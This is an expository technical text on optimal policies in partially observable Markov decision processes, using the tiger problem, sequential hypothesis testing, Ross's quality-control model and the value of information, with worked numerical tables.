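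### One belief, different actions

An agent that has heard two more roars on the left than on the right has a belief of 0.970. The table gives the value of each first action at this belief, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards, and the belief above which opening the right-hand door is strictly best.

| Stages left | Open right at 0.970 | Listen at 0.970 | Best action | Open right if belief is above |
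|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.68 | −1.00 | open | 0.900 |
| 2 | 5.68 | 6.62 | listen | never strictly best |
| 3 | 4.68 | 6.60 | listen | never strictly best |
| 4 | 9.40 | 5.84 | open | 0.933 |
| 5 | 9.10 | 9.83 | listen | 0.979 |
| 6 | 10.29 | 9.93 | open | 0.965 |

The best action changes four times, although the agent's belief about the tiger is the same in every row. With five stages left, opening now would leave four stages for the next game, worth 2.42 from an even belief. Listening first leaves three stages after the door opens, worth 2.72, and also makes the choice of door safer. These gains outweigh the penalty of 1 for listening. With six stages left, opening now leaves five stages, worth 3.61, and the agent should open the door. From seven to ten stages left, opening remains the better action, though by only 0.09 at eight.

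So a belief-state policy for a finite horizon has to include the number of stages left. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025), a paper on planning when several models might be correct, describes the standard finite-horizon method as computing a new set of alpha vectors for each stage. How sure the agent must be before it opens a door can therefore depend on how many stages remain.

The same pattern appears in Krishnamurthy's textbook case of a machine that may be worn out, which its owner can keep running or replace. Suppose that a replacement costs 4, a worn machine costs 3 per stage to run, and a new one costs nothing to run and won't wear out in the time available. Suppose also that the machine's output gives no evidence about its condition. An owner who puts the probability of wear at 0.6 expects to lose 1.8 per stage by keeping the machine. They should keep it with two stages left, when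 the expected loss is 3.6, but replace it with three left, when the expected loss is 5.4. Deadlines in statistical testing have a similar effect.

The best action can change with the number of stages left without breaking time consistency. An agent that listens at a belief of 0.970 with five stages left and would open at the same belief with four is following its original plan, which specified both actions.

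### When the horizon never gets shorter

In a discounted problem with no final stage, an agent with a given belief faces the same decision problem at every stage. For example, if a discount factor of 0.95 represents a 5% risk that the game ends after each round, a player who has survived fifty rounds has the same prospects as a new player with the same belief. Some optimal policy is therefore *stationary*, meaning that it gives one action for each belief, whatever the time. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* accordingly describes a single set of alpha vectors for this case.

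Finite horizons lead to the same policy if they are long enough. Kaelbling and colleagues solved the discounted tiger problem stage by stage and found that the structure of the optimal policy stayed the same from 56 stages to 105, by which point their program could no longer distinguish one stage's values from the next.

Hahsler and Kamalzadeh, in *pomdp*, the guide to a software package of that name, solve the problem with a discount factor of 0.75 and find five alpha vectors:

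| First action | Value if the tiger is on the left | Value if the tiger is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| open left | −98.55 | 11.45 |
| listen | −10.85 | 6.52 |
| listen | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| listen | 6.52 | −10.85 |
| open right | 11.45 | −98.55 |

The last two lines cross at a belief of about 0.947. One roar on the left raises the agent's belief from 0.50 to 0.85, which is below the crossing, and a second raises it to 0.970, which is above. Together, the five vectors give the rule that Cassandra and colleagues found in 1994, which is to listen until one side leads by two roars and then open the other door. An agent that follows this rule listens 2.7 times per game on average and finds the prize in 97% of games.

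At a discount factor of 0.95, the same rule is still optimal from an even start, but it is worth 19.4 instead of 1.93 because later games count for more. Discounting also removes the alternation in the table above. With a factor of 0.75, the agent should open a door at a belief of 0.970 however many stages are left, since it gains too little from timing its actions to fit a distant end. The last stage still matters at other beliefs, such as 0.92, where the agent should open a door if it has one action left but listen if the game has no fixed end.

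Kaelbling and colleagues draw the two-roar rule as a *plan graph*, a diagram in which each node is an action and each arrow shows where to go after an observation. The tiger graph has five nodes. The agent starts at a central node marked "listen". A roar on the left moves it to a second listening node, and another roar on the left moves it to "open right". A roar on the right at the second node sends it back to the centre. Roars on the right lead to "open left" in the same way, and opening either door leads back to the centre whatever the agent hears. The agent never calculates a posterior, but the graph still gives the best action for every posterior the agent can reach.

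An agent that starts with a strong prior may need extra nodes. If its prior is 0.99 that the tiger is on the left, it should open the right-hand door immediately, and if its prior is 0.90 it should listen first. After it opens a door, each new game starts at 0.50, so it never returns to those extra nodes.

### How the signal and the stakes change the rule

Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the correct side only 65% of the time. Each roar now multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, instead of 5.67, so a lead of two roars gives a posterior of 0.775. Kaelbling and colleagues find that the agent should now wait for a lead of five, which gives a posterior of 0.957. The graph grows from five nodes to eleven because the agent may still be listening with a lead of up to four roars on either side.

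The required posterior has barely changed, from 0.970 to 0.957, but the lead in roars needed to reach it has more than doubled. The agent listens about 15 times per game on average. At a discount factor of 0.75, this policy is only slightly better than listening forever, with a value of −3.57 from an even belief compared with −4. The best lead also depends on the discount factor. At 0.95, a lead of six does slightly better than five, because a more patient agent loses less by waiting for the extra evidence.

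A smaller penalty for meeting the tiger has the opposite effect. Cassandra and colleagues report that as the penalty falls, the agent should listen only once, and eventually not at all. When listening is 85% accurate and the discount factor is 0.95, reducing the penalty from 100 to 20 makes one roar enough to justify opening a door. If the penalty is only 2, the agent should open a door without listening, since a wrong guess loses little and the next game starts sooner.

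### Policies that don't fit on a small graph

The tiger problem is unusual in that its long-run value function has finitely many straight pieces. MIT's *Solving POMDPs Offline* (2026) points out that when this is true, a controller with finitely many nodes is optimal. In other problems the number of pieces keeps growing with the horizon, and the limiting value function may be curved. A curved value function is still convex, but no finite list of alpha vectors describes it exactly. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* extends the finite-horizon theory and identifies a class of stationary policies, called *finitely transient*, whose value functions have finitely many pieces.

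Kaelbling and colleagues note that the size of a problem gives no known limit on the size of its best plan graph. The 65% version of the tiger problem has as many states, actions and observations as the 85% version, but its best plan graph has more than twice as many nodes.

An agent that can accept a small loss doesn't need the exact surface. Sawaki and Ichikawa (1978), in *Optimal Control for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes over an Infinite Horizon*, showed that for any tolerance, there is a policy within that distance of the optimum that divides the beliefs into finitely many flat-sided regions and takes a single action in each. To find such a policy, the agent can compute the value function for a long enough finite horizon, then at every stage act as though that many stages remained.

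## When does the policy reduce to a threshold on the posterior?

A *threshold policy* changes action only when the posterior crosses fixed levels. The long-run rule for the tiger problem is one, with two cut-offs. If we know in advance that a problem has such a policy, we only need to find a few numbers instead of an action for every belief. Statisticians worked out the first large class of these problems, in which the agent gathers evidence about a fixed fact and then makes a single decision.

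### Testing two hypotheses

Suppose a buyer must accept or reject a shipment that is either good or bad, and a wrong decision costs 100. The buyer can first test items for 1 each, and each test is correct with probability 2/3. If *b* is the probability that the shipment is good, the expected cost is 100(1 − *b*) for accepting and 100*b* for rejecting.

Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, analysed the general problem, in which the agent can stop at each stage and take a definite action or pay to keep sampling. They solved it explicitly for the case with two actions, random sampling and a cost proportional to the number of observations, which is the buyer's case.

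Each pass doubles the odds that the shipment is good and each fail halves them. A buyer who starts at *b* = 0.50 can therefore track the lead, which is the number of passes minus the number of fails.

| Lead at which the buyer stops | Chance of a wrong decision | Average number of tests | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no tests) | 0.500 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 1.0 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 3.6 | 23.6 |
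| 3 | 0.111 | 7.0 | 18.1 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 10.6 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 14.1 | 17.1 |

The buyer should wait for a lead of four. The exact limits on the posterior are 0.074 and 0.926. A lead of three gives a posterior of 0.889, inside the limits, and a lead of four gives 0.941, outside them.

### Why each stopping region is an interval

The buyer minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, so the best achievable cost at each belief is the lowest of the plans' straight lines. This makes the cost *concave*, meaning that a straight line drawn between two points on its graph never passes above the graph.

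Accepting at once is one of these plans, and its line is 100(1 − *b*). As with the policy trees for the tiger problem, a plan that is best at two beliefs is also best at every belief between them.

So the beliefs at which accepting is best form a single interval. It includes *b* = 1, where a test would cost 1 and could change nothing, so it runs from some upper threshold to 1. By the same reasoning, the beliefs at which rejecting is best run from 0 to some lower threshold. The buyer keeps testing while the belief is between the two thresholds.

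Wald and Wolfowitz (1950), in *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, proved that such sets of beliefs are convex in considerable generality, even with infinitely many possible decisions. Krishnamurthy gives a version for any POMDP in which one action ends the process, including those where the hidden state changes while the agent waits. He uses this to derive a single cut-off for detecting a change of regime.

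The argument works because the expected cost of stopping is linear in the posterior. It does not apply to testing, whose expected cost is not linear because the buyer's next action depends on the test result. In the buyer's problem, the testing region is a single interval only because it lies between two stopping intervals that start at opposite ends of the posterior's range.

### Why the limits stay still

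A buyer who holds *b* = 0.80 after two tests should do the same as one who holds it after 200, and the limits never change. This assumes that the results are independent and equally informative given the truth, that every test costs the same, and that there is no deadline.

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the data if the shipment is good divided by their probability if it is bad. The posterior odds are the prior odds times this ratio, so for a buyer with a given prior, stopping at fixed limits on the posterior is the same as stopping when the ratio leaves a fixed interval. This rule is Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*. From an even prior, the buyer stops when the ratio reaches 16 or 1/16. A buyer who starts at *b* = 0.20 should stop at the same posteriors, but this prior has the same effect as two fails from an even prior, so the buyer stops when fails lead by two or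 passes lead by six.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error probabilities as low needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whichever hypothesis is true. The result does not depend on a prior. A buyer who fixed the number of tests in advance would need 21 to match the accuracy of the lead-of-four rule, which uses 10.6 on average.

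### What moves the limits

The limits depend on the costs. If each test costs 3 instead of 1, the buyer should stop at a lead of two, where the posterior is 0.80. If each costs 0.1, the buyer should keep testing until the lead is eight, where the posterior is about 0.996. Raising only the cost of accepting a bad shipment moves the upper limit closer to 1.

A deadline makes the limits depend on time as well. Suppose that the buyer can run only a few more tests.

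| Tests still allowed | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.343 | 0.657 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.775 |
| 3 | 0.158 | 0.842 |
| 4 | 0.135 | 0.865 |
| no limit | 0.074 | 0.926 |

A buyer who is 80% sure should run another test if three remain but decide at once if only two remain. A test is worth less near the deadline because there is less time to follow it up.

Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* (2007), study a random deadline whose known distribution does not depend on the evidence. The loss is 1 for a wrong choice, *c* for each period, and *d* for missing the deadline. They prove that in each period the beliefs at which the agent should continue form a single interval, possibly empty, and that this interval lies inside the previous period's.

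The proof compares the expected loss from stopping with the expected loss from continuing, each as a function of the posterior *p*. Apart from the time already spent, the loss from stopping is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, so its graph is a tent that peaks at *p* = 0.50. The loss from continuing is concave and lies above the tent at 0 and 1, where more evidence can't help, so it can fall below the tent only on a single interval. Waiting one period raises the loss from stopping by exactly *c* and the loss from continuing by at least *c*, because the deadline is also closer. The interval can therefore shrink but not grow.

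Frazier and Yu require the penalty for missing the deadline, *d*, to be at least 0.5, the expected loss from a blind guess. If the penalty is smaller, an undecided agent may prefer to let time run out, and the interval can widen as the deadline approaches.

The proof also assumes that the chance of the deadline arriving next, given that it has not yet arrived, never falls. A fixed date meets this condition. If the chance is constant, as when a game has a 5% risk of ending after every round, the limits are constant too, so they need not meet. The paper therefore goes too far in its closing claim that the limits must eventually meet whenever a deadline is certain to come.

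If the chance of the deadline striking falls over time, the limits on the posterior can widen. Suppose the deadline has a 50% chance of striking during the buyer's first test, at a cost of 100, and otherwise never strikes. A buyer with a posterior of 0.50 should guess at once, for an expected cost of 50, because starting a test costs at least 51. A buyer who nevertheless gets past the first test should keep testing until the posterior reaches 0.926.

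### When the size of the stakes is unknown

The buyer knows that a mistake costs 100, but often an agent knows neither which option is better nor by how much. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) compares the two situations. The agent in the paper chooses between two items of unknown value, observes a noisy signal of each and pays a constant cost per unit of time.

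If the agent knows the size of the difference in value but not its direction, the best rule is to stop when the odds reach a fixed limit, as in Wald's test. If its prior for each item's value is a normal distribution, it should stop when the expected difference exceeds a limit that falls steadily towards zero.

Suppose the two signals are still level after a long time. An agent who knows that one item is better by a fixed amount must attribute this to noise, so it is in the same position as at the start and should keep gathering evidence. An agent who does not know the size of the difference concludes that it is probably small. A wrong choice would lose little, so this agent should stop gathering evidence.

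Fudenberg and colleagues also give an approximate formula for the limit. If the noise and the prior spread are both 1 and time costs 0.05 per unit, an agent that stops at time 9 is about 59% sure that it is choosing the better item, and one that stops at time 24 is about 52% sure, so the required posterior falls almost to 50%.

The falling threshold is consistent with a stationary belief-state policy. A belief about a difference in value has a mean and a variance, and here the variance shrinks on a fixed schedule whatever the signals are. An agent that tracked both could use the same rule at all times. Because elapsed time determines the variance, the rule can also be written as a threshold on the mean that changes with time.

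The cost of time can also move the limits. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if the agent can stop only at a finite set of times, any finite boundary is optimal for some schedule of time costs. So an observer who sees an agent act on less certainty as time passes can't tell from that alone whether the cause is a deadline, a rising cost of waiting or uncertainty about the stakes.

### Conditions for a monotone policy

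In the problems so far, the agent's actions don't change the hidden state. A machine's owner can also repair it, and may have more than two actions. The natural generalisation of a threshold policy is then a *monotone* policy. Suppose the actions are listed in a sensible order, such as replace, service, keep. A policy is monotone if, as the probability of the better state rises, the action it chooses never moves back towards the start of the list.

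Krishnamurthy sets out sufficient conditions for two hidden states:

- Every action costs no more in the better state than in the worse one.
- Moving one step up the list of actions adds less cost, or saves more, in the better state.
- Favourable observations are relatively more likely in the better state, and the action does not affect the observation probabilities.
- Under every action, a better state now makes a better state next period at least as likely.
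- Moving one step up the list raises the chance of a good state next period by at least as much, or lowers it by no more, when the current state is good.

Under these conditions, the advantage of each action over the one below it grows with the probability of the better state. Once the higher action is preferable, it stays preferable as that probability rises, so with *U* actions the policy needs at most *U* − 1 cut-offs.

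The machine example, in which the owner either keeps or replaces the machine, satisfies all five conditions. Keeping the machine is costly only if it is worn, while replacing it costs the same either way. The machine's output gives the same evidence whichever action the owner has taken. The owner should therefore keep the machine when the probability that it is good is above a cut-off, and replace it otherwise.

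*Structural Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Albright, 1979) gives conditions under which the optimal reward and the optimal action are both monotone in the belief. The result covers problems with two hidden states and actions meant mainly to improve the system rather than inspect it, and the examples are maintenance and advertising. Inspection is most useful at intermediate beliefs, so it has no natural place in the ordering of actions. Adding just an inspection to the problem can require a more complicated policy.

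### Ross's four regions

Ross (1968), in *Quality Control Under Markovian Deterioration*, considers a production process that is either good or bad. In each period a good process turns bad with some probability, and it then stays bad until someone revises it, meaning repairs it. The manager has three actions:

- Produce an item without looking at it. This costs nothing if the process is good and 4 if it is bad, but the manager doesn't see which.
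- Produce an item and inspect it, for 6. This reveals the state of the process.
- Revise the process, for 10. It makes no item that period.

In Ross's example the probability of deterioration is 0.1, there are eight periods and no discounting. Let *p* be the probability that the process is bad. After uninspected production it becomes 0.1 + 0.9*p*. After an inspection it is 1 if the process was bad and 0.1 if it was good, since a good process may deteriorate before the next period. After a revision it is also 0.1. So the lowest expected cost with *n* periods left is the smallest of

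- produce: 4*p* + *V*ₙ₋₁(0.1 + 0.9*p*)
- inspect: 6 + *p* *V*ₙ₋₁(1) + (1 − *p*) *V*ₙ₋₁(0.1)
- revise: 10 + *V*ₙ₋₁(0.1)

with *V*₀ = 0. Working backwards from the last period gives the following policies.

| Periods left | Best action as *p* rises from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | produce at every belief |
| 3 | produce up to 0.923, then revise |
| 4 | produce up to 0.727, then revise |
| 5 | produce up to 0.610, then revise |
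| 6 | produce up to 0.534, then revise |
| 7 | produce up to 0.471, inspect up to 0.492, then revise |
| 8 | produce up to 0.404, inspect up to 0.489, produce up to 0.522, then revise |

With eight periods left, the manager should produce without looking, then inspect, then produce without looking again, and finally revise as the process becomes more suspect. (Ross cuts the last figure to 0.521.) The expected costs at four beliefs are:

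| *p* | Produce | Inspect | Revise | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 16.05 | 17.59 | 19.22 | produce |
| 0.45 | 18.93 | 18.78 | 19.22 | inspect |
| 0.50 | 19.13 | 19.18 | 19.22 | produce |
| 0.60 | 19.53 | 19.97 | 19.22 | revise |

At *p* = 0.50, a manager who produces without inspecting will have a belief of 0.55 next period. With seven periods left, that is above the threshold of 0.492, so they will revise. An inspection now can improve on this only by showing that the process is good and the revision unnecessary. That would save 7.91, the difference between 17.13 for revising with seven periods left and 9.22 for continuing with a process known to have been good. The probability of this is one half, so the inspection is worth 3.96. Inspecting costs 6 and producing without inspecting has an expected cost of 2, so the inspection adds 4 to the cost, slightly more than it is worth.

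At *p* = 0.45, the manager who produces without inspecting would also revise next period. But the chance of finding a good process is now 0.55, so inspecting is worth 4.35 and its extra cost is 4.20. As *p* rises, the benefit of inspecting falls by 7.91 per unit of probability while its extra cost falls by only 4, and the two are equal at *p* = 0.489.

Putting off a revision that is coming anyway for one period saves 2.09, because the repaired process then has one period fewer in which to run up costs. The item made in the meantime carries an expected loss of 4*p*, so delay is better than revising at once as long as 4*p* is below 2.09, or up to *p* = 0.522. Inspecting is better than revising only up to 0.505. Between these two beliefs, producing for another period is therefore the best action, and this second producing region extends down to 0.489.

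The geometry is the same as in the buyer's problem. Inspection reveals the state and revision resets it, so the cost of each is linear in the belief, and each is best over a single interval. Blind production leads to another uncertain belief, so its cost is curved and its region can split into separate intervals. For the infinite-horizon discounted problem, Ross proves that some optimal policy has at most these four regions, in this order.

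He also gives conditions for simpler policies. If revision costs at least *C*/(1 − γ(1 − π)), where *C* is the loss on a bad item, γ the discount factor and π the probability of deterioration, the manager should never revise or inspect. With a loss of 4, a discount factor of 0.95 and a deterioration probability of 0.1, this minimum cost is about 27.6.

According to Ross, Girshick and Rubin stated in *A Bayes Approach to a Quality Control Model* (1952) that three regions (produce, inspect, revise) were enough to minimise the long-run average cost of a similar process. Howard Taylor gave the first counterexample in 1965. Ross's example uses a simpler model, in which an inspection gives complete information. He left open whether four regions are always enough when an inspection gives only partial information.

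The extra region is small and easily disappears. A manager with eight periods left who ignored it, choosing between inspecting and revising instead, would lose at most 0.065 out of a total of about 19. With nine periods left, the same costs give an ordinary threshold policy, which is to produce up to a posterior of 0.570 and revise above that, without inspecting. A manager minimizing average cost over an unlimited run would not inspect either. The example shows that the best policy may not be a threshold, even with two hidden states and simple costs, but it doesn't show that a threshold would be a bad approximation.

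### Three or more hidden states

Beliefs over two hidden states can be written as single numbers, so any two can be ordered, but beliefs over three states fill a triangle and have no obvious order.

Suppose a machine is worn, fair or new, and beliefs A and B give these states probabilities (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). B looks better because it gives less probability to "worn" and the same probability to "new". If a reading then rules out "worn", A becomes (0, 0.33, 0.67) and B becomes (0, 0.43, 0.57), so A is now better. This way of ranking beliefs is of little use for comparing policies, because a single observation can reverse it.

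The *monotone likelihood ratio order* avoids this. One belief is higher than another if the ratio of its probability to the other's never falls from the worst state to the best. Krishnamurthy gives the example of (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). The ratios are 0.67, 1 and 1.2, so the first belief is higher. Bayes' rule multiplies both beliefs' probabilities of a given state by the same likelihood, so it changes every ratio by the same factor. If two agents with these beliefs see the same evidence, the first agent's belief therefore stays higher.

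The prediction step can still destroy the order of the beliefs. If the two worst states swap places between periods, the beliefs become (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), with ratios of 1, 0.67 and 1.2, so neither is now higher. The transitions must therefore preserve the order of the states. Many pairs of beliefs were also never comparable.

Krishnamurthy credits William Lovejoy (1987) with showing that, under suitable conditions, the value function is monotone in this order, so a higher belief means a lower expected cost. This doesn't make the policy monotone, because it doesn't determine how the difference in expected cost between two actions changes with the belief. In 2015 Krishnamurthy wrote that finding conditions that determine this for general POMDPs with three or more states was an open problem. Albright had already noted difficulties in extending the two-state result.

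Problems with one stopping action are easier to analyze. The stopping region is convex for any number of hidden states, but the region for continuing may be in separate pieces. Krishnamurthy rules this out by assuming that costs fall as the state improves, that observations and transitions respect the order of the states, and that the extra cost of continuing is largest in the worst state and smallest in the best.

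His proof uses straight lines across the triangle from the corner for the worst or best state. Along each line, the probability of that state changes while the other two keep the same ratio, so any two beliefs on the line can be ordered. The policy can switch only once on each line. The switching points form a curve that replaces the single cut-off, with stopping on one side and continuing on the other. He suggests approximating the curve by a straight boundary, which takes *X* − 1 coefficients for *X* states, and estimating the coefficients by simulation.

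A threshold on the probability of the most likely state can't always determine the best action, because the best action can differ between beliefs that give that state the same probability. Suppose there are three states, choosing the wrong one costs 100, and a single test, which costs 25, shows for certain whether the second state is the true one. An agent with the belief (0.6, 0.4, 0) should run the test, because it will reveal the true state for a total cost of 25, while choosing the first state without testing has an expected cost of 40. An agent with the belief (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) should choose the first state immediately, also at an expected cost of 40. Testing would raise its expected total cost to 45, because with probability 0.8 the agent would still be unsure between the first and third states.

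### Restart problems

Some problems with many hidden states have a simple policy because the agent can reach only a small part of the belief space. In *Threshold Structure of Optimal Policies in Restart POMDPs*, Avrachenkov, Piunovskiy and Zhang (2026) study a system that an agent can either leave alone or restart. While the system is left alone, its state changes without the agent observing it. A restart draws a new state from a fixed distribution, and the agent observes that state. There may be infinitely many possible states.

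Between restarts the agent learns nothing, so its belief depends only on the state it last saw and the time since then. After each restart the belief moves along a fixed path, and the agent only has to choose when to restart again.

The best policy is to restart after a certain time if, from every state, the expected running cost one period later is at least as high as the cost now. Under this condition, the expected cost of the hidden state never falls along the path. The value of waiting therefore never improves, while the prospects after restarting are always the same, so once restarting is better, it stays better. If the states also have an order that the transitions preserve, the agent should restart no later when the last state it saw was worse.

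For a machine with two states, this is a threshold on the posterior. If the machine was last seen in good condition and wears out with probability 0.1 per period, the probability that it is worn rises to 0.10, 0.19, 0.27, 0.34 and so on, so each posterior corresponds to one waiting time. With more states, there may be no single probability to compare with a threshold, but the waiting time still works as a cut-off.

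This model doesn't cover Ross's manager, who can inspect the process without repairing it. Besides waiting, Avrachenkov and colleagues allow only one action, which both inspects and resets, so no third option can split the waiting region. The condition on costs also excludes faults that clear up by themselves. If the expected cost rises for a while and then falls, the best action may be to restart after a moderate wait but not after a long one, when the fault has probably gone.

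## When is it worth acting in order to learn?

The manager in Ross's quality-control problem sometimes pays for an inspection that does nothing to the process itself. At a probability of 0.45 that the process is bad, the inspection adds 4.20 to the expected cost of the current period and saves 4.35 later. Any decision to gather evidence comes down to a comparison of this kind. The saving is the *value of information*: the gain in expected reward from being able to see a signal before choosing. If *E*(*a*) is the expected reward of action *a* now and *E*(*a* | *o*) its expected reward after signal *o*, then the value of information is

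Σₒ Pr(*o*) maxₐ *E*(*a* | *o*) − maxₐ *E*(*a*).

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, set out this calculation in 1966 by imagining a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity. The value of the clairvoyant's answer is an upper limit on the value of any test or expert opinion about that quantity. In the tiger problem with one action left, an agent at *b* = 0.50 expects a reward of −1. If it knew where the tiger was, it would get 10, so knowing is worth 11. At *b* = 0.95 the agent expects 4.5, so knowing is worth only 5.5.

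### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a Bayesian's choice. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, restates the proof, which takes two lines. Let *U*(*a*, *s*) be the reward for action *a* in state *s*. The agent's current probability for each state is the average of the posteriors it might come to hold, so the value of choosing now is

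maxₐ Σₒ Pr(*o*) Σₛ Pr(*s* | *o*) *U*(*a*, *s*).

If the agent looks first and then chooses, the value is

Σₒ Pr(*o*) maxₐ Σₛ Pr(*s* | *o*) *U*(*a*, *s*).

The two expressions differ only in the order of the maximum and the sum over signals. The second is never smaller, because an agent that sees the signal before acting can always ignore it. The value function is convex for the same reason.

The two values are equal when a single action is best after every possible signal, so a signal that could not change the action is worthless, however far it moves the belief. Take an agent with one final choice in the tiger problem that can hear one free roar beforehand. At *b* = 0.50 the roar moves the belief to 0.85 or 0.15, but the agent keeps both doors shut either way, so the roar is worth 0. At *b* = 0.90 the same roar is worth 6.93, because a roar on the right would stop the agent from opening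 the right-hand door. At *b* = 0.99 it is worth 0, because even a roar on the right would leave the belief at about 0.95 and the agent would still open the right-hand door.

Leonard Savage proved a form of the theorem in 1954, before Good, and Skyrms reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s. Skyrms also shows that the result holds even when the evidence does not arrive as a definite fact. Roughly, it is enough that the agent trusts its future probabilities, so that its present probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to have later.

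### What the theorem assumes

Skyrms lists the premises that the short proof leaves unstated. One is that looking doesn't change the world. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. Another is that the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Someone who expects to misread the evidence, or choose badly afterward, can reasonably decline to look. The theorem also assumes precise probabilities.

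Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* collects cases in which looking does more than provide information. A reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography for its suspense should refuse a free plot summary, because knowing the villain would spoil the novel. In another case, a predictor has filled a black box and a white box. If she predicted that you would check the weather through the window, the black box holds $1 and the white box nothing. Otherwise the white box holds $2 and the black box nothing. You think each prediction equally likely. If you don't look outside, you take the white box and expect $1. You should not look, because looking would make you confident that she predicted it, and you would then take the black box, which before looking you expect to be worth only $0.50.

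That verdict comes from causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by its effects. The theorem also fails under evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it is evidence for. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if she expects you to leave behind a second box that visibly holds $1,000. Skyrms describes an evidential reasoner who refuses a free peek into the opaque box. After peeking, they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. Skyrms argues that the theorem survives under causal decision theory if the states are specified carefully. Schwarz is not persuaded, partly because of the weather case.

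These disputes don't affect the ordinary POMDP. In that model, the agent's choice of action gives no evidence about the hidden state, and any side effect of looking, such as a burnt match, already appears in the transition rule *T* or the reward rule *R*.

### Signals that are worth buying only together

Gathering evidence usually carries a penalty, and an agent can choose badly if it weighs that penalty against the value of the next signal alone. Suppose that an agent in the tiger problem thinks the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and must finally either open a door or walk away for a penalty of 1 (the equivalent of listening on the last move). Before choosing, it can listen for roars at a penalty of 1 each.

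One roar is worth 0, because 0.85 is below the bar of 0.90. With two roars, the chance that they match is 0.745. The belief in the likelier side is then 0.97, and opening the other door is worth 6.68. If they disagree, the agent walks away. Its expected reward before paying for the roars is

0.745 × 6.68 − 0.255 × 1 = 4.72,

compared with −1 for walking away at once. The two roars together are worth 5.72 and cost 2.

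| Roars bought in advance | Value of all of them | Added by the last one | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 5.72 | 5.72 | 2 | 3.72 |
| 3 | 6.42 | 0.70 | 3 | 3.42 |
| 4 | 8.61 | 2.19 | 4 | 4.61 |
| 5 | 8.97 | 0.36 | 5 | 3.97 |

An agent that evaluates roars one at a time never listens to the first and walks away with −1. Even after hearing the first roar, it could stop too early, because the third raises the expected reward by less than the penalty for listening, while the third and fourth together raise it by 2.89 for a total penalty of 2. Listening until one side leads by two is better than listening to a fixed number of roars. Its average listening penalty is about 2.7 and its net gain is 4.99. Solving the Bellman equation finds this plan because it compares whole policy trees instead of valuing each signal on its own.

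Howard found that the values of separate pieces of information can also fail to add up in a problem with a single decision. A company bids for a contract without knowing its own cost or the lowest rival bid. Its cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. The company's best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its cost would add 1/96, and knowing the rival bid would add 27/96. Knowing both would add 29/96, more than the sum of the two. Once the company knows the rival bid, knowing its own cost is worth 2/96 instead of 1/96, because it can then undercut the rival exactly when the contract would make a profit.

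The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz (1984) argued that the first small amount of information often has no marginal value. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, gives the intuition. With finitely many actions, each action is best over a region of beliefs, so a signal that moves the belief only slightly usually leaves the best action unchanged. Chade and Schlee (2000), in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, point out that free information is never harmful, so if the first small amount has no marginal value and the information is useful at all, its returns must increase over some range. In the tiger problem, a single roar is worth nothing until its accuracy passes 90%, and after that its value rises by 1.1 for each percentage point.

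Radner and Stiglitz's result, that the marginal value of information is zero at the point of no information, holds only under certain conditions. Chade and Schlee's *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2002) notes that the original assumed finitely many states and signals, which rules out most economic models of gathering information, and gives more general conditions. De Lara and Gilotte's *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2007) gives a condition on the information alone that guarantees the zero marginal value, whatever the decision-maker's preferences.

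Whitmeyer objects that whether a little information is worth anything depends on how you measure its amount. A roar of 85% accuracy lowers the agent's entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, from 1 bit to about 0.61. A messenger who reveals the tiger's location with probability 0.39, and otherwise says nothing, lowers it by the same amount on average. Yet the roar is worth 0, while the messenger is worth 0.39 × 11 = 4.29. Whitmeyer proves that if the decision-maker gets the most useful signal of each size, information has diminishing returns from the start and even a little is worth something, but if they get the least useful, a little is worth nothing at almost every prior. An agent that can choose its questions should therefore prefer a small chance of a decisive answer to a guaranteed hint that would not change its decision. An agent that can only listen for roars should either listen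 enough times that the roars could change its decision or not listen at all.

### Actions that are best in no hidden state

Listening is the best action when the agent thinks the tiger is equally likely to be in either place, but an agent that knew where the tiger was would never listen. Inspection in Ross's model is likewise useful only under uncertainty, since a manager who knew the condition of the process would have no reason to inspect it.

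Some actions of this kind teach the agent nothing. The philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A would relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure the patient and the other would kill him, and the doctor can't tell which is which. If a cure scores 10, relief 8 and death −100, then B and C are each worth −45 at even odds and A is worth 8, although the doctor knows that A is not the best drug. Jackson used the case to argue that what a person ought to do depends on their probabilities, not on what would turn out best.

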